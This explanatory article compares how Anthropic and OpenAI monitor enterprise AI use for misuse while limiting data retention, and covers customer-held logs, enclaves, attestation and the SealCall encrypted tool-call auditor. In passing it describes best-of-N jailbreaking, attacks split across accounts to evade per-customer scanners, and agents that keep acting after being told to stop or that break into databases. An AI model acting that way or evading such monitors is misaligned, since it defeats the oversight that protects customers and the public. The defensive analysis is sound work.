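Scores are not enough to catch every attack, however. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The scores would show many risky requests, but the provider has to compare the requests themselves to see that they are versions of the same one. In other attacks, no single step looks risky. Listing the computers in an office, writing a friendly email to a new employee and compressing a folder are ordinary tasks that are suspicious only in combination, so each would multiply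 the odds by about 1. Stored text also lets a provider look for an attack that nobody knew about when the requests arrived, whereas an old score reflects only what the classifier could recognize at the time.

A provider could store embeddings instead of the text. Embeddings are the numbers that Clio uses to group similar conversations, but they can reveal sensitive content from the original, as Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*.

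So there is a good case for keeping the text for a while, but that doesn't settle who should keep it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for everything customers sent to or received from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. The rule also applies to later models with similar capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) now had to accept storage to use the new models, but they could do so in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others.

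By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags some of it, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The rule allowed storage and some human review, but not training. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

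Anthropic argued that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it would miss such misuse. The company also wanted to catch agents that misbehave on their own and thieves who use a customer's stolen credentials. Each of a thief's requests may look ordinary, and only a change from the customer's usual traffic reveals the theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

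Anthropic admitted that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's August article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that customers remained unhappy even after Anthropic exempted the latest version of its Opus model.

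### OpenAI's alternative

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about the danger. Some users probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts or disguise an attack as research. An agent may also keep acting after its user has told it to stop, and a check of one exchange could miss this.

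OpenAI disagreed about the remedy. It argued that many organizations can't let a provider keep sensitive content without breaking their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. Under its system, software would look for patterns across requests, but OpenAI's staff would not see the text, even when the software raised an alert.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. He added that any system that detects behaviour over time has to retain some information.

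### What regulated customers wanted

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves storage of conversation text to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from more than 100 organizations, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

These customers generally accepted the need for monitoring, and many already monitor their own staff for insider threats. They objected to giving another company custody of their data. A bank that does so has to notify its clients, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. The customers also wanted their own employees to review any alerts, because strict rules limit who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety, and these firms already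 have staff trained and cleared to handle them.

This account comes from Anthropic and the customers who helped it, whom Help Net Security calls a self-selected group of large buyers. The objections are specific and believable, but they don't show what smaller firms would want, especially those without a security team.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR, so for nearly three months those customers could work without the storage that Anthropic had called necessary. This suggests that Anthropic thought the extra risk from approved customers was tolerable for a while. It doesn't prove that the storage was unnecessary, since an attack that Anthropic missed might never have come to light.

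### Following a request through both systems

Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on November 23. Suppose that an analyst at a bank asks Claude to summarize a confidential merger plan:

1. Claude answers. The safeguards that check individual requests still apply.
2. Software writes an encrypted safety record to the bank's own account with Amazon or Google. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The software then promptly deletes its temporary copies.
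3. The bank keeps the record for 30 days under its own encryption keys and pays for the storage.
4. Monitoring software scans the stored records for patterns. Metz reports that it does this in occasional 15-minute scans.
5. If it finds a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the kind of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses.
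6. The bank's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and other metadata but can't open the transcripts.

On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring software, and the data stay within its environment.

Exame also reports that the bank's employees can't read the stored records directly. To see the transcript that an ID refers to, they may therefore need the bank's own application logs or a special way to open the record. Anthropic's reason for restricting access may be that the records can contain its model's full reasoning, which it normally shows only in summary.

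OpenAI's system is similar. The customer controls the storage, automated software reviews the text, and the customer receives the full alert.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The customer's cloud storage | Storage that the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the text | Automated software run by Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems |
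| What the customer receives | A Safety Case with transcript IDs | The full alert |
| What the provider receives | An alert and metadata | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | The customer, which reports back | The customer, which can share evidence to appeal |

In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the encrypted text itself and the customer would control the keys.

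### What "zero" leaves out

Under both systems, a log exists for some time after the model has answered, so a thief can try to copy it and a court can demand it. In the New York Times case, OpenAI said the order to preserve chats did not affect ZDR customers because the company had never had their data. A customer that stores 30 days of conversations for safety monitoring loses some of that protection, since a court could order the customer to hand them over. DeepLearning.AI's article noted in August that neither company had addressed whether a lawsuit against the provider could also reach those logs.

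OpenAI can also move a customer to a different arrangement. OpenAI now lists several, with quite different consequences:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores | Human review by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR | No prompts or responses, for eligible features | No |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | None of the text, which stays in the customer's storage | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Text in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
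| Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Possible |

(Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are an exception to all of these.)

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for a model from a particular customer, after written notice. It can impose Safety Retention when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity". OpenAI's August promise to keep offering ZDR is therefore a general policy that allows individual exceptions. This lets the company investigate a suspicious customer, but the customer can't be sure that its contract will last.

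Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. A random sample helps estimate how common a fault is, but makes it hard to connect one attacker's requests. If OpenAI kept a random tenth of all requests, it would keep an average of 2.4 of the 24 in the earlier example, plus any that a classifier had flagged.

ZDR also doesn't cover every feature. A law firm might send its questions to Claude under ZDR but upload a client's contract through Anthropic's Files API. Anthropic would keep the file until the firm deleted it or it expired. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that their ZDR arrangement doesn't cover.

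### Software has to read what it scans

Both companies promise their staff can't see the stored text. But the text has to be decrypted before software can search it for attacks. DeepLearning.AI's article points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different claim from "our systems can't see it".

A customer that holds the key can record each use of it and withdraw access. The key also protects the text from a thief who copies the storage. It gives little protection against the scanner, which the customer has authorized to read everything. If someone changed the scanner so that it copied out client names as well as looking for attacks, the key would still decrypt the text for it.

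The companies' models already read every prompt to answer it, so a scanner doesn't give software access to anything new. But a model normally needs the text for seconds or minutes, while the scanner can go back to it for 30 days and compare it with everything else the customer has sent. A faulty or compromised scanner could therefore expose far more.

### When the customer ignores an alert

The customer usually has good reason to act when an alert points to stolen credentials, since the thief is using its account and perhaps its data. The customer may also know more than any outside reviewer. For example, a bank can check whether it recently hired someone to test its defences, which Anthropic might never learn from the transcript.

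But some alerts concern the customer's own conduct. If a company's agent breaks into a competitor's database, its managers may prefer not to investigate. If criminals have set up the company as a front, they will close every case as a false alarm. Even an honest firm may be slow to respond because, as Help Net Security observes, the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

The provider gets its own alert, which the customer can't block by ignoring its copy. OpenAI can use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against an account. Both companies also restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out some criminals. These safeguards are reasonable against a customer that repeatedly triggers severe alerts, but weaker when there is only one alert and the customer offers a plausible excuse.

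Anthropic originally argued that storing conversations would let it compare activity across accounts. If the software scans each customer's storage separately, attackers who use several customers' stolen credentials could be harder to detect. For example, an attacker who sends four requests through each of six companies will look almost innocent in all six. The provider could combine numerical scores from the six companies without moving any text, but it would miss patterns that only the text reveals.

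### Correcting a false alarm

When an alert is wrong, the provider has to correct it without seeing the evidence. Suppose a hospital's security team tests its own network and OpenAI receives an alert marked as a serious cyber risk. Under the older approach, a reviewer could read the requests and see that the hospital was testing its own network. Now OpenAI has to rely on the label or on whatever the hospital chooses to send. If OpenAI suspended every account at the 63% mark in the earlier example, 37 of every 100 suspensions would be mistakes.

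The hospital can appeal and share the relevant conversations, but it may then have to reveal the material it wanted to protect. OpenAI gave few details in August about how it would handle false positives, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*.

The detector is also harder to improve. Anthropic promises not to train its models or classifiers on EFS data, so it can't use the hospital's harmless requests as examples of what not to flag. If customers report that 70 of 100 cases were false alarms, Anthropic will know that the detector is poor but not what triggered the false alarms. Customers could volunteer some examples, and developers could write artificial ones. Neither would fully replace the real requests, because the customers with the most sensitive work are the least likely to share it.

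### How a customer can check the software

Unless customers can verify what a scanner does, they have to trust the provider's description of it. In August, DeepLearning.AI reported that neither company had published an independent audit of its scanner's design or the criteria for judging activity unsafe. Gogia also considers verification the hard part, since security firms have worked with derived signals for a generation.

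Confidential computing could provide some of that verification. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes it as a combination of two elements. One is an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which isolates a program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the cloud company's own software. The other is remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside. A safety scanner could use them as follows:

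1. The provider has independent experts inspect the scanner's code and publishes the code's fingerprint.
2. A processor loads the code into an enclave, calculates its fingerprint and signs the result with a key that only genuine processors of that type have.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the enclave.
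4. The scanner reads the text inside the enclave and releases only an alert.

If someone altered the scanner to copy out client names, its fingerprint would change and the customer's software would refuse to send the key.

The inspected code could also limit how much each alert reveals. With 20 categories and four levels of severity, there are 80 possible alerts, so each one carries at most log₂(80), or about 6.3, bits of information, less than the eight bits computers normally use to store a single letter. A long series of alerts, or their timing, could still reveal more.

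Attestation doesn't show that the code is good, so someone competent has to read it. A system can also use attestation incorrectly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a system that Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages. In an early version, an attacker could reuse a genuine attestation report on a different connection. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a single connection. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the audit's 28 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight less serious ones unresolved. The audit shows that such a system can have serious flaws and that outsiders can find them if the company gives them access.

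Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, enclaves and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He leads OpenAI's work on such systems and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are difficult because every new version of a scanner has a new fingerprint. A provider will want to change the scanner the day a new kind of attack appears, but customers can't rely on the new version until someone has inspected it.

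OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model is processing them. Customer-controlled storage alone doesn't do this, because an ordinary model server handles the text unencrypted before it reaches the customer's storage. With private inference, any safety check would have to run inside the same protected environment as the model. Customers comparing these systems should ask where their text is stored, what code can decrypt it, and who has inspected that code.

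### Auditing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues described SealCall, a system that uses this method to check an AI agent's tool calls before they run.

In one example, an office agent may read internal price lists but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email is safe to send, an outside auditor would normally need to see the instructions, the recipient and the text. This could reveal the company's costs to the auditor, even if the auditor then blocked the email.

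SealCall instead gives the text to a controller on the user's side. The controller selects the relevant history, turns it and the proposed call into a list of numbers z, and encrypts the list. The auditor holds similar lists r₁, r₂ and so on, which represent known unsafe calls. It calculates the similarity between z and each of them while they are all encrypted. The controller decrypts the results and takes the highest:

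score = max(z · r₁, z · r₂, …)

If the score is above a threshold, the controller blocks the call. Otherwise it releases that exact call, and any change to the call requires a new check.

On 1,252 proposed calls from public agent trajectories, SealCall had a mean F1 score of 0.840. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe calls that a system catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision):

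F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If both shares were 84%, SealCall would miss 16 of every 100 unsafe calls, and 16 of every 100 calls it blocked would be safe. As with other graders, a larger share of the calls it blocked would be safe in ordinary use, because unsafe calls are presumably rarer there.

The encrypted and unencrypted versions reached the same decision in all 760 measurements. With 256 numbers per list and 16 unsafe examples, each encrypted calculation took 0.176 seconds on average, which is fast enough for many tool calls.

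The privacy guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The auditor must be "semi-honest", meaning that it performs the agreed calculation even if it tries to learn something from what it sees. The controller must be trustworthy, because it reads the text, holds the secret key and decides whether the call runs. The arrangement suits a company that wants protection from its own agent's mistakes, but not a provider that suspects the company, which could tamper with the controller or ignore its result.

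SealCall also examines one proposed call at a time, along with the earlier steps of the same task, so it wouldn't by itself link the parts of an attack spread over several accounts. For now, scanning readable text inside an enclave seems more practical for linking them, because a language model can compare whole conversations there.

### Consumer chats

These arrangements are for organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans and that the new system doesn't change their data settings. Anthropic's ZDR also excludes its consumer plans. A lawyer's questions about a client may stay in storage her firm controls, but if she uses a personal account to ask about her own divorce, the provider logs the conversation.

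The technology could protect consumers too. Apple runs cloud AI features in *Private Cloud Compute*, and Meta's system for WhatsApp uses enclaves. But EFS and Private Safety Processing also rely on a customer that can investigate alerts, and a person with a private account has no security team. If that person is planning an attack, an alert sent only to them would warn them that the provider had noticed.
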